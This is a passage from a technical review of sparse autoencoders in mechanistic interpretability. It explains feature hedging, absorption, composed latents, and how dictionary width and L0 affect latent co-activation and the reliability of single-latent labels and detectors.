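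Adding a second latent removes the problem for the two correlated pairs. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with as many latents as features learned the true directions despite the correlation, which agrees with the range condition above. In these experiments, hedging therefore requires a shortage of latents as well as correlation. They argue that SAEs trained on language models almost certainly have too few latents, since even very wide ones still seem to miss features, and they detected hedging in SAEs trained on two models.

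### How absorption hides a nested pair

Nested features cause problems even when there are enough latents. In the first example, f₁ occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with f₂ on 10%. If the SAE has two latents, one of them can store both features, because f₂ (the child) never occurs without f₁ (the parent). The table compares this arrangement with one latent per feature.

| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
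|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (30% of tokens) | latent 1 at strength 1 | latent 1 at strength 1 |
| Parent and child (10%) | latents 1 and 2, each at strength 1 | latent 2 at strength 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average total activation | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, but absorption is sparser, whether sparsity is measured by the number of active latents or by the sum of their activations. The sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error.

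The SAE can do this because its encoder and decoder directions may differ. Latent 1 keeps the correct decoder direction, (1, 0), but has the encoder direction (1, −1), which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 when the child is also present. Latent 2 has the encoder direction (0, 1.41), which responds only to the child, and the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), which writes both features. In hedging, the encoder and decoder tilt in the same way, and Chanin and colleagues use this difference to distinguish hedging from absorption.

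In their example, a latent seems to represent US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents. Its decoder direction and most of its top texts would support the label "US cities" but wouldn't show which cities are missing.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contains a general construction of the same kind. It starts with a latent that fires on several sub-concepts and scales down its encoder until its response to one sub-concept, the weakest, drops below the threshold. A new latent then fires on that sub-concept instead. The construction proves that a one-layer encoder can produce absorption, but it doesn't show how often training produces it.

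Absorption can make the latents for two positively correlated features negatively correlated. In the example, the parent feature is present on 40% of tokens and the child on 10%. They occur together on 10% of tokens, compared with the 4% expected if they were independent, so their observed/expected ratio is 2.5 and their phi coefficient is 0.41. But their latents never fire together, which gives a ratio of 0 and a phi of −0.22. Someone who saw only the latents would conclude that the two features exclude each other, even though the child implies the parent.

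The relation still shows in the decoder directions, whose cosine similarity is 0.71. Costa and Tolooshams use the term "unrealized overlap" for latents whose directions overlap but which don't fire together, and their effective interference measure is zero for such a pair. Absorption can cause this pattern, but latents that cover adjacent stretches of a circle also have similar directions and may rarely fire together. To distinguish the cases, a researcher could look at tokens on which only the more specific latent fires and check with another method, such as a linear probe, whether the general property is present.

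### Latents for combinations

Merging two features into one latent can also reduce total activation when neither feature implies the other. Dalili and Mahdavi argued that the L1 penalty favours one diagonal latent over two perpendicular ones, so it can favour a single "red triangle" latent over separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs take this saving. Their data had two sets of two features, which can be pictured as two colours and two shapes. Every example contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network learned to compress the four features into two numbers and then recover the features from those numbers. It stored the two features of each set in opposite directions, and the directions for one set were perpendicular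 to those for the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed activations.

The SAEs mostly learned the four pairs. In the first version, the two features in each example always had equal strength, and only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found any true features. This isn't very surprising, because the data contained only scaled copies of four pairs. But when the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more consistently.

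The penalty can explain that as well. If the strengths are x and y, the separate latents have a total activation of x + y. The pair latents need a total of √2 times the larger of x and y for exact reconstruction, because a second pair latent makes up any difference between the two strengths. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 for the separate latents and 0.94 for the pair latents, so the penalty is still slightly lower with the pairs.

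The researchers next let 75% of the examples contain only one feature. More SAEs found true features, but many still did not, and no learning rate or penalty strength reliably fixed this. By the same calculation, the true features now have the lower average activation, about 0.63 against 0.77 for the pairs. The remaining failures may therefore come from training settling in a poor solution rather than from the objective.

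Adding a penalty on similar decoder directions did not help either. The four pair directions are the four true directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same and both solutions receive the same penalty.

Anders and colleagues warn that two sets of two features are a special case, because there are exactly as many pairs as features. Five colours and three shapes make 8 features but 15 pairs, and two sets of 100 make 200 features but 10,000 pairs. Each pair also becomes rarer as the sets grow, so Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the separate features when the sets are large. Composed latents are therefore most likely for unusually common combinations, or when an SAE has more latents than it needs for the separate features.

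When an SAE has more latents than there are features, it can learn latents for combinations of features, even if the features are independent. In one toy experiment, an SAE had eight latents for four perpendicular features, each present on 20% of examples independently of the others. One of the extra latents fired when two particular features were both present, and the individual latents for those features did not fire on those examples. Each of these individual latents would therefore fire on 16% of examples. If they were independent, they would fire together on about 2.6% of examples, but they never do.

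Two latents that rarely fire together can represent nested features, independent features that have a separate latent for their combination, or mutually exclusive features like Monday and Tuesday. Latents for "red triangle" and "red circle" also rarely fire together, even though they share the feature "red".

In that experiment, a tied SAE did not learn the combination and left the spare latents unused. It can't easily switch off the "red" latent for red triangles, because it uses the same direction to detect red and to reconstruct it.

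### What a one-layer encoder cannot discount

Even with correct decoder directions, an SAE has to infer which latents should be active. When two decoder directions overlap, activity along the shared part is evidence for both latents, but once one latent accounts for that activity, the evidence for the other weakens. Statisticians call this explaining away. For example, wet grass may be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, because rain already explains the wet grass.

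A standard encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it can correct for other latents only in a fixed way. This may be enough for two latents in two dimensions, as with the encoder direction (1, −0.75), whose weighted sum did not depend on latent B. But for the sum not to depend on any other latent, the encoder direction must be perpendicular to all of their decoder directions. When there are many more latents than dimensions, those decoder directions normally span the whole space, so no such encoder direction exists.

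Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, proved that the limitation applies even to two features. In their model, each feature is present or absent independently of the other, and the activation is the sum of the present features' directions plus Gaussian noise. The two directions overlap but are not parallel. Vafaii and colleagues asked whether a one-layer encoder could give the exact probability that feature 1 is present.

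The proof shows that an encoder that applies a function to e₁·x cannot give the exact probability that feature 1 is present. Its output stays the same when x moves at right angles to e₁, so it always changes fastest along the line through e₁. The direction in which the exact probability changes fastest depends on x. Where x makes it clear whether feature 2 is present, the log-odds of feature 1 rise fastest along d₁, the direction of feature 1. Where feature 2 is in doubt, the steepest direction tilts away from d₂, the direction of feature 2 (if the overlap is positive), because evidence that feature 2 could also explain counts for less.

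The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once they use fixed thresholds. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether a latent fires in them depends on all the others. But TopK only keeps the largest values and doesn't subtract what one latent has already explained from the evidence for another.

A proof that an encoder can't be exact doesn't establish how large its error will be. Vafaii and colleagues worked out an example in which rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%. Holding the wetness of the lawn constant, they compared the exact probabilities with those from the best one-layer encoder they could fit.

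| | Exact probability | One-layer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, roof evidence neutral | 29% | 22% |
| Sprinkler, roof evidence neutral | 29% | 14% |
| Rain, roof wet | 96% | 96% |
| Sprinkler, roof wet | 3% | 6% |

The encoder underestimates the sprinkler's contribution when the roof is uninformative and overestimates it when rain already explains the wet lawn. Overestimates can make two latents fire together even when their features are independent, so the encoder can also cause above-chance co-activation.

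The offset added to each latent's input can create another dependence. Costa and Tolooshams show that, in a tied SAE, the offset can compensate for the average contribution a latent receives from others active at the same time. Suppose two latents' directions overlap by 0.3, and the latents usually fire together at strength 1. Each then receives an input of 1.3, and an offset of −0.3 brings its activation back to 1. But when one of them should fire alone, its input is only 1, and the same offset lowers its activation to 0.7. Each latent's activation therefore depends partly on whether the other is active. A tied SAE without an offset has to rely on separating the two directions instead.

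An encoder trained on the usual combinations of features may fail on unusual ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with synthetic data in which some features never occurred together during training. For example, the training data might combine feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but pair features 1 and 3 only in the test. SAEs recovered the features poorly on the new combinations. The FISTA algorithm, which refines the code for each activation over many steps, recovered them almost perfectly when given the true feature directions.

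That comparison changes both the inference method and the directions, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated their effects. They kept the directions an SAE had learned and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. This did not close the gap, because the SAE's decoder directions were substantially wrong. An older method that also used FISTA while learning the directions did better on small problems but failed when the number of features was large. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is learning the directions rather than inferring the code.

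Better inference can still matter, because an SAE learns its directions from the codes its encoder produces. If the encoder activates the wrong latents throughout training, replacing it afterwards won't fix the directions already learned. Vafaii and colleagues tested inference during training with an iterative method in which active latents can suppress others that overlap with them. On synthetic data with 16,384 features in 256 dimensions, they scored how well the learned directions matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 0.28 without any interaction between latents and 0.69 with suppression. The comparison used one training run per condition and a different kind of model from a standard SAE, but it suggests that inference is hard to separate from learning the directions.

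There is some evidence that the gap extends to language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified text using codes from different methods. With Gemma-2-2B, codes refined separately for each activation beat those of TopK SAEs on all eight datasets they tried. These classification tests can't show whether the latents match the model's own features.

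## How dictionary size and sparsity change the dependence

Anyone who trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has and roughly how many can be active at once. Wider SAEs and sparser SAEs both show less co-activation, but this doesn't necessarily make their latents easier to interpret one at a time. Part of the drop is because each latent is active less often on average, and part can be because training has built correlations between features into individual latents.

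### The chance baseline

If exactly k latents are active on a token, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, out of the p(p − 1)/2 pairs in a dictionary of p latents. The average pair therefore fires together on this fraction of tokens:

k(k − 1) / (p(p − 1))

With k = 30, the average pair of latents fires together on about 1.5 in a thousand tokens for a dictionary of 768 latents and 3.6 in ten million for one of 49,152. This fraction falls about 4,100-fold even if the dependence between latents doesn't change. In a sample of two million tokens, the average pair would fire together about 3,000 times in the smaller SAE and less than once in the larger one.

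The formula holds no matter which latents fire together. Suppose an SAE has six latents and exactly two fire on each token. If all 15 possible pairs are equally common, each pair fires on 1/15 of tokens. If the latents instead fire only in three fixed pairs, each on a third of tokens, the average across all 15 pairs is still 1/15, even though each latent now predicts its partner perfectly.

If the number of active latents, k, varies from token to token, k(k − 1) has to be averaged over tokens. An SAE with 10 active latents on half of its tokens and 50 on the other half has an L0 of 30, but its average pair fires together 46% more often than if 30 latents were active on every token. Two SAEs can therefore have the same width and L0 but different baselines.

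The Jaccard similarity expected between independent latents also depends on how often they fire. It is about 0.02 for two latents that each fire on 30 of every 768 tokens, and about 0.0003 if they each fire on 30 of every 49,152.

Costa and Tolooshams varied k and p in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. Average co-activation closely followed the formula when p counted only latents that ever fire. The TopK design nearly guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the latents are independent.

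The other two factors in effective interference, activation strength and decoder overlap, depend on what the SAE learned. When k increased, pairs fired together more often but with weaker activations, and their decoder directions overlapped less in most versions of the SAE. These changes partly offset each other, and net interference showed no consistent trend. When p increased, co-activation fell while strength and overlap changed less. Costa and Tolooshams present the sweep as an illustration, not a scaling law. They ran each setting once and treat the widest tied SAEs with caution because these reconstructed the activations poorly.

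Width also doesn't change how many other latents are active alongside the one being read. With k = 40 there are always 39, whether the dictionary has a thousand latents or a hundred thousand. A wider dictionary only makes any particular latent less likely to be among them.

### Smaller clusters in wider dictionaries

Across the seven GPT-2 Small SAEs that Clarke and colleagues compared, the number of latents active per token rose with width at first, then leveled off at about 30. The raw co-activation rate fell with each increase in width, as the baseline predicts.

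Pairs of latents that fired together more often than they would if they were independent also became less common as the SAEs got wider, which is better evidence. The clusters got smaller, and the share of latents in clusters fell before levelling off. Clarke and colleagues conclude that finer-grained latents fire more independently, and that co-activation is mainly a problem in small SAEs.

The plateau is a reason to doubt that larger dictionaries will eliminate the problem. If the clustered share stays constant while the dictionary doubles, the number of clustered latents doubles too. Since the clusters also get smaller, there must be more of them, although Clarke and colleagues describe large SAEs as having fewer clusters.

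The limit of 200 latents on the largest cluster could also produce some of the trend. It is 26% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest, so it is stricter for wide SAEs. A fairer comparison would be to shuffle each latent's firings across tokens, build clusters from the shuffled data, and count how many more clusters the real data contain at each width. This would also take much more text for the wide SAEs, because the average pair of latents in the widest SAE needs about eight billion tokens to have as many expected joint firings as the average pair in the narrowest has in two million.

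Clarke and colleagues suggest that the trend arises because a small SAE might have room only for general latents such as "red" and "circle", which must fire together on a red circle, while a larger one could have a single "red circle" latent. The URL cluster might disappear in the same way. They expect clusters caused by ambiguity to behave differently, because if a wider SAE gives each meaning of a word its own latent, more latents might fire when the meaning is unclear.

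### Hedging falls with width

Less co-activation would help interpretation more if each latent also came closer to representing a single feature. Chanin and colleagues tested whether latents do this by measuring feature hedging. They reasoned that if a latent has partly blended in another feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent.

They therefore train an SAE with L latents, make a copy, and add 64 new latents to the copy. Both versions then train on the same additional tokens, so any systematic difference between them should come from the new latents. For each original latent i, let δᵢ be its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its decoder direction in the other one. The hedging degree h is the average over all L original latents of

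‖part of δᵢ in the span of the new decoder directions‖ − ‖part of δᵢ in the span of 64 random directions‖

The second term subtracts the overlap that random changes would produce. In the earlier hedging calculation, the single latent tilted from (1, 0) to about (0.96, 0.29). If a new latent took over the second feature and the old one returned to (1, 0), δ would be (0.04, −0.29). Its component along the second feature has length 0.29, so this latent would add 0.29 to the average before the subtraction.

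The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes only the general latent's encoder, and so can't be mistaken for hedging.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging degree in Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. It fell steeply as width increased and was especially high at 4,096 latents and below. It did not reach zero in any SAE, even at the largest width. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages blending positively correlated features.

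They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to HTML code that includes CSS files, which control a web page's appearance. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking such files, lost the most in the new latent's direction. The attribute is also used for linking other things, so its latent looks like a general one that had blended in part of a more specific feature.

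The exact way the score falls as the dictionary grows is harder to interpret, because the score is an average over latents. Adding 64 latents increases a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most latents in the larger SAE probably have nothing to do with the 64 new features, which lowers the average even if some latents still hedge heavily. A positive score is good evidence that hedging occurs, but a score ten times lower need not mean that individual latents hedge ten times less.

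### What replaces hedging in wider SAEs

Chanin and colleagues describe absorption, unlike hedging, as getting worse as the SAE gets wider. In their toy models, absorption happens only when the specific feature has its own latent, and a wider SAE has more latents for specific features. For example, each time another US city got its own latent, the latent for US cities could stop firing on that city. The paper draws this contrast in general terms and does not measure how quickly absorption grows with width.

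In the earlier calculations for the nested pair, an SAE with one latent shows hedging and an SAE with two latents shows absorption, so co-activation does not reveal the relationship between the two features at either width.

A wider dictionary can also have latents that represent combinations of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

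Their first method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the new latent mostly repeats what is already there, and they call it a *reconstruction* latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify each latent by the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, latents below 0.7 count as novel.

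By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52. So adding latents can capture some information that the smaller SAE missed, as well as divide up what it already had.

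Reconstruction latents matter more for co-activation. Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with the matching groups from the larger one. On average, this lowered both the error and the number of active latents. The larger SAE used fewer active latents to represent similar information, so some pairs that used to fire together no longer needed to. In some cases, one latent had split into several more specific ones. In others, a single latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as we would expect if it combined them.

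They illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active for a blue square. If all the combinations are equally common, "blue" and "square" fire together on one example in nine in the small SAE, which is the rate expected if they were independent. In the larger SAE, no two latents fire together, even though each one contains two features, a colour and a shape.

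The relationships now appear in the decoder directions. If the six original directions are perpendicular, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share "blue". Half of the 36 pairs in the larger dictionary share a colour or a shape. The larger SAE has made these shared features harder to see, and someone who looked only at firing records would wrongly conclude that it had removed every relationship.

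Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

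A language model then received the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with their closest matches from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

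This is good evidence that latents in the large SAE share interpretable parts, but it doesn't prove that those parts are the true features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It is also an SAE, so the same bias toward sparse codes may make its units combinations too. The four wrong options in the matching test were random, which makes the right one easier to spot. Decoder directions can also overlap because related features, such as the months, lie close together in the language model, so overlap does not always mean that an SAE has merged two features.

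These *composed latents* each put into one unit the kind of combination that the weekday and quantity clusters spread across several latents. The same change that removes a cluster may therefore produce a latent with more than one feature in it, as the "red circle" explanation of Clarke and colleagues implies. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is right for every purpose, and recommend trying several and choosing the one that works best for the task.

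### Smaller clusters at lower L0

Lowering L0 also reduces co-activation because fewer active latents form fewer pairs. An SAE with 80 active latents has 3,160 co-active pairs on each token, while one with 22 has 231. If the two SAEs have the same width, the average pair of latents fires together about 14 times less often in the sparser one.

Clarke and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs that differ in L0 and found that the sparser ones had smaller clusters on average. They first identified the layer-12 "of" cluster in an SAE with an L0 of about 80. An SAE with the same number of latents and an L0 of 22 had a similar cluster of five latents, but the phrases fell into more distinct categories. They suggest that sparser SAEs rely less on composition and form fewer clusters of this type.

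An SAE that can use only 22 latents to represent a token has little room to use three of them for one quantity. It may lose the distinction between "many of" and "most of", or it may represent more of the meaning with one latent. Clarke and colleagues didn't test which happened.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) that low L0 itself makes latents blend features. They claim that the correct L0 is the average number of features present, and that SAEs below it learn the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of choice instead, and plot reconstruction error against it to show how much error rises with greater sparsity.

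The smallest test used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of examples, so two were present on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another. The SAE had five latents, one for each feature. With L0 set to 2, it learned all five features correctly.

They then set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct solution, so any error had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no components of one another. When they changed the correlation to −0.4, the latents gained a negative component instead. The blending grew with the strength of the correlation and with the shortage of active latents, and there was none when the features were uncorrelated. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

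Negative components make a latent especially hard to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. Nobody would guess this from the texts that activate the latent most strongly.

A two-feature example from their proof shows why blending reduces the error. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of examples and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and only one latent may fire at a time. With one latent for each feature, the SAE misses one whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If latent 1 instead points along a 60:40 mixture of the two features, the error falls to about 0.15.

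The SAE can reduce the error further, to zero, by keeping latent 1 unchanged and making latent 2 represent both features together. With no limit on L0, separate latents for the two features would fire together on 40% of examples, compared with the 32% predicted by chance, but under the limit latents 1 and 2 never fire together. Absorption produces this same arrangement of latents, so a low L0 can favour absorption as well as hedging.

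The general proof, which covers tied SAEs without biases, shows that the true directions are not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Its argument implies that any two features that ever occur together are pushed towards *positive* blending, even if they are negatively correlated. The experiments found negative components instead, probably because the trained SAEs have a decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The latents then only need to correct for departures from that average, and those departures have the same sign as the correlation.

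### The true dictionary can have a worse error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with 50 perpendicular features that had random correlations. On average, 11 of the features were present at once. They trained SAEs with 50 latents and different values of L0. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also blended features, but many latents remained correct.

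They then built an SAE directly from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with blended latents. Anyone comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. This matters because claims that one SAE design is better than another often rely on plots of reconstruction against sparsity.

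When an SAE started training with an L0 of 2 that was gradually raised to 11, many of its latents were still wrong at the end. Starting at 20 and lowering L0 to 11 produced an SAE with the correct features. Training with too low an L0 seems to lead to a solution that is hard to correct by raising L0 later.

Chanin and colleagues found that L0 had only a minor effect on hedging degree in language models. Their finding need not conflict with these results, because hedging degree measures how much existing latents change when an SAE gets new ones. If a latent blends features because too few latents can fire at once, adding latents under the same limit doesn't remove the cause, so the latent may hardly change. Hedging degree is therefore likely to miss much of the blending that a low L0 produces.

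The best L0 is also higher for a wider SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same 50 features. An SAE this narrow should represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present on average. The latents were indeed cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, though they still blended in some of the missing features. Someone who doubles the number of latents without raising L0 may therefore go from a suitable L0 to one that is too low.

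The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied had nearly the same L0 at very different dictionary sizes, 42.4 with 3,072 latents and 43.9 with 98,304. If the toy result carries over, the widest of these SAEs are the furthest below the L0 they need, although nobody knows how many features GPT-2 represents on a typical token.

### Estimating the right L0 in language models

In a language model the true features are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of blending in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should become more similar. The metric, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

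c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Suppose two latents should be perpendicular but both contain a third feature with weight 0.3. Their cosine similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. One such pair has no visible effect on c_dec, the average similarity across all pairs, but a common feature mixed into thousands of latents raises it noticeably. In the toy model with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near that L0 when the 50 features had to fit in 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap.

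They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. They also used sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text, on more than 100 tasks. The best results came at about the same L0. This agreement strengthens the case because sparse probing doesn't use decoder similarities.

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate a correct L0 of about 200 to 250. Most public SAEs for which they found a reported value have an L0 below 100. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs behind many co-activation results are also below the estimated range, including the one Li and colleagues used (L0 of 41) and the one in which the "of" cluster first appeared (L0 of about 80). These SAEs have about 16,000 latents, so their best L0 may be somewhat lower than 200, but it is probably still higher than their actual L0.

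The estimate is still rough. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range above the elbow, so it was more useful for ruling out low L0 values than for identifying the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using it with other tests. There may not be one correct L0 for a whole SAE. In layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less at high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

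The metric also assumes that the true directions are close to perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features can share directions in the network that represents them, in which case even a correct dictionary would contain some similar directions. The SAE with the lowest c_dec might then have lost real relationships between features. This possibility doesn't explain why classification also gets worse at low L0, so the warning about very sparse SAEs is better supported than the exact figure of 200.

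### Where the correlation goes

Clarke and colleagues' clusters suggest that wider and sparser SAEs have more independent latents, while the toy experiments suggest that sparser SAEs have worse latents. Both can be true because co-activation measures only the dependence *between* latents. A combination of two features can appear as two latents that fire together or as one latent that contains both features, and only the first case adds to the co-activation count.

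A wider SAE also finds new features and removes some hedging, so its latents may be easier to read, and a drop in co-activation does not always hide a correlation in this way. A researcher could check whether pairs also fire together less often relative to chance, and whether the average similarity of decoder directions stays low. If co-activation falls while decoder similarity rises and classification gets worse, individual latents probably mix correlated features.

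Nobody has yet run all these checks on the same set of SAEs. The "of" cluster would be a good place to start. If the "some of" latent at an L0 of 22 contains more of the "all of" direction than its counterpart at an L0 of 80, then the lower L0 gives cleaner categories but a less pure latent.

The table separates what experiments have measured from what follows only from toy models or arithmetic.

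| Change | Co-activation | Hedging | Absorption | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More latents, same L0 | Average rate falls by arithmetic; clusters get smaller | Measured to fall steeply, but not to zero; too low an L0 can still cause blending | Expected to rise, because more specific features get their own latents | Fewer meanings spread over several latents; more composed latents |
| Lower L0, same number of latents | Average rate falls by arithmetic; clusters get smaller | Rises in toy models once L0 is below the number of features present; similar signs in language models | Expected to rise, because absorption needs fewer active latents | One cluster became less compositional; the combination may have moved into single latents |
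| L0 above the number of features present | Average rate rises by arithmetic | Features also blend in toy models, but many latents stay correct | Not measured | Not measured |

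## When labelling, detecting or steering with one latent goes wrong

Dependence between latents causes problems only when someone relies on one latent alone. A label can fail because the latent stops firing when nearby words change. A detector can miss cases because other latents represent the rest of the concept. Steering with a latent can have effects its label doesn't describe, even when the label is accurate. The evidence is better for steering failures than for label failures, because steering experiments intervene in the model directly, while the main evidence about labels comes from comparing which latents fire on different sentences.

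### Labels that fail after one more adjective

Someone who labels a latent "shovel" will expect it to fire on a yellow shovel too. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns and SAEs for eight language models of up to 27 billion parameters. They put each noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Then they added one to five compatible adjectives, for colour, size or condition, and counted how many of those latents were no longer active on the noun.

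Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's latents. The latents therefore did not work like a list of properties, where "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The loss was smaller in early layers. In deep layers, one adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents, and five adjectives increased the loss by roughly another 20 percentage points.

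SAEs can do much better than this when the features are independent. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data and activated two known features together. If the SAE was wide enough, this activated nearly the same latents as activating the two features separately.

TopK SAEs are an exception, because they can't pass this test however well they represent the words. Suppose a TopK SAE always has 32 active latents and "yellow" adds five new ones on the word "shovel". Five of the old ones must then switch off, a loss of 16%, even if all of them still apply. The GPT-2 Small SAEs in the study have this limit, so their losses are weak evidence about how meanings combine. But the Gemma and Mistral SAEs, which have no fixed number of active latents per token, also lost latents.

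Bolik and colleagues looked for explanations that would make the loss less serious, such as the model having already used the latent in an earlier layer. They applied the same SAE to the activations of all earlier layers. For SAEs in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, this detected about 60% of the lost latents, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for SAEs in early and late layers. For many lost latents, the information had therefore been in the model, but a person reading only one layer would have missed it. Most of these latents had an input close to zero on the noun, so they had dropped below their thresholds without being strongly suppressed. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, nearly all had a clearly negative input.

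Bolik and colleagues conclude that feature absorption is not the main cause of the loss. The Gemma SAEs have a nested design meant to reduce absorption, but their losses followed the same broad pattern as those of the other SAEs. This is fairly weak evidence, because the SAEs belong to different language models. Comparing two SAEs for the same model that differ only in the nested design would be a better test.

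A test for interference added random latent directions to the activation of the bare noun. In the Gemma models, this switched off a comparable share of latents in some early and middle layers but didn't reproduce the rise with depth. Interference may therefore account for some of the loss.

The 20–60% figure probably overstates how often a good noun label fails. Adding "yellow" also changes the word before the noun and the noun's position in the sentence. A latent for "noun directly after *a*" should switch off, but it still counts as lost. A barely active latent also counts as much as a strongly active one. Comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is the shovel" would show how much of the loss comes from any small change in wording.

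Even so, the usual label scores would do little to reveal this problem. When Bolik and colleagues scored automatic labels, lost latents did only slightly worse than latents that stayed active, often within the error bars. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that latents with similar themes were difficult to distinguish in Llama 3.1, which suggests that a reasonable label can still fit several latents.

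Even when individual latents have readable labels, together they don't describe a word the way people do. Bolik and colleagues measured the similarity of two words by the share of active latents they have in common. This overlap was essentially unrelated to people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It also didn't sort words into human categories more reliably than the raw activations did. In Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with the human categories peaked at 0.30 for the latents and 0.43 for the raw activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In several Gemma models, the two were close.

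Many labels are still good enough to use alone. In the weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues studied, each of the seven latents for days fired on the right day, and only the hub latent had a seriously misleading label. A label is most likely to be reliable when the latent responds to a particular word or name, and least likely when it responds to something that comes in many forms.

### Detectors that miss part of a concept

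The simplest detector flags a text whenever one latent exceeds a threshold. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents in their test responded to only one concept, but each concept involved many latents. A detector built on a single latent would therefore raise few false alarms for other concepts but miss many cases of the concept it was meant to detect.

How much a second latent improves detection depends on how often it fires together with the first. Suppose ten latents each fire on 30% of the texts that contain a concept, and a detector flags a text when any latent it uses fires. With one latent, it catches 30% of these texts. With all ten, it catches 97% if they fire independently, because the chance that none fires is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they always fire together, it still catches only 30%. False alarms add up in the same way. If each latent also fires independently on 1% of other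 texts, at least one of the ten will fire on nearly 10% of them.

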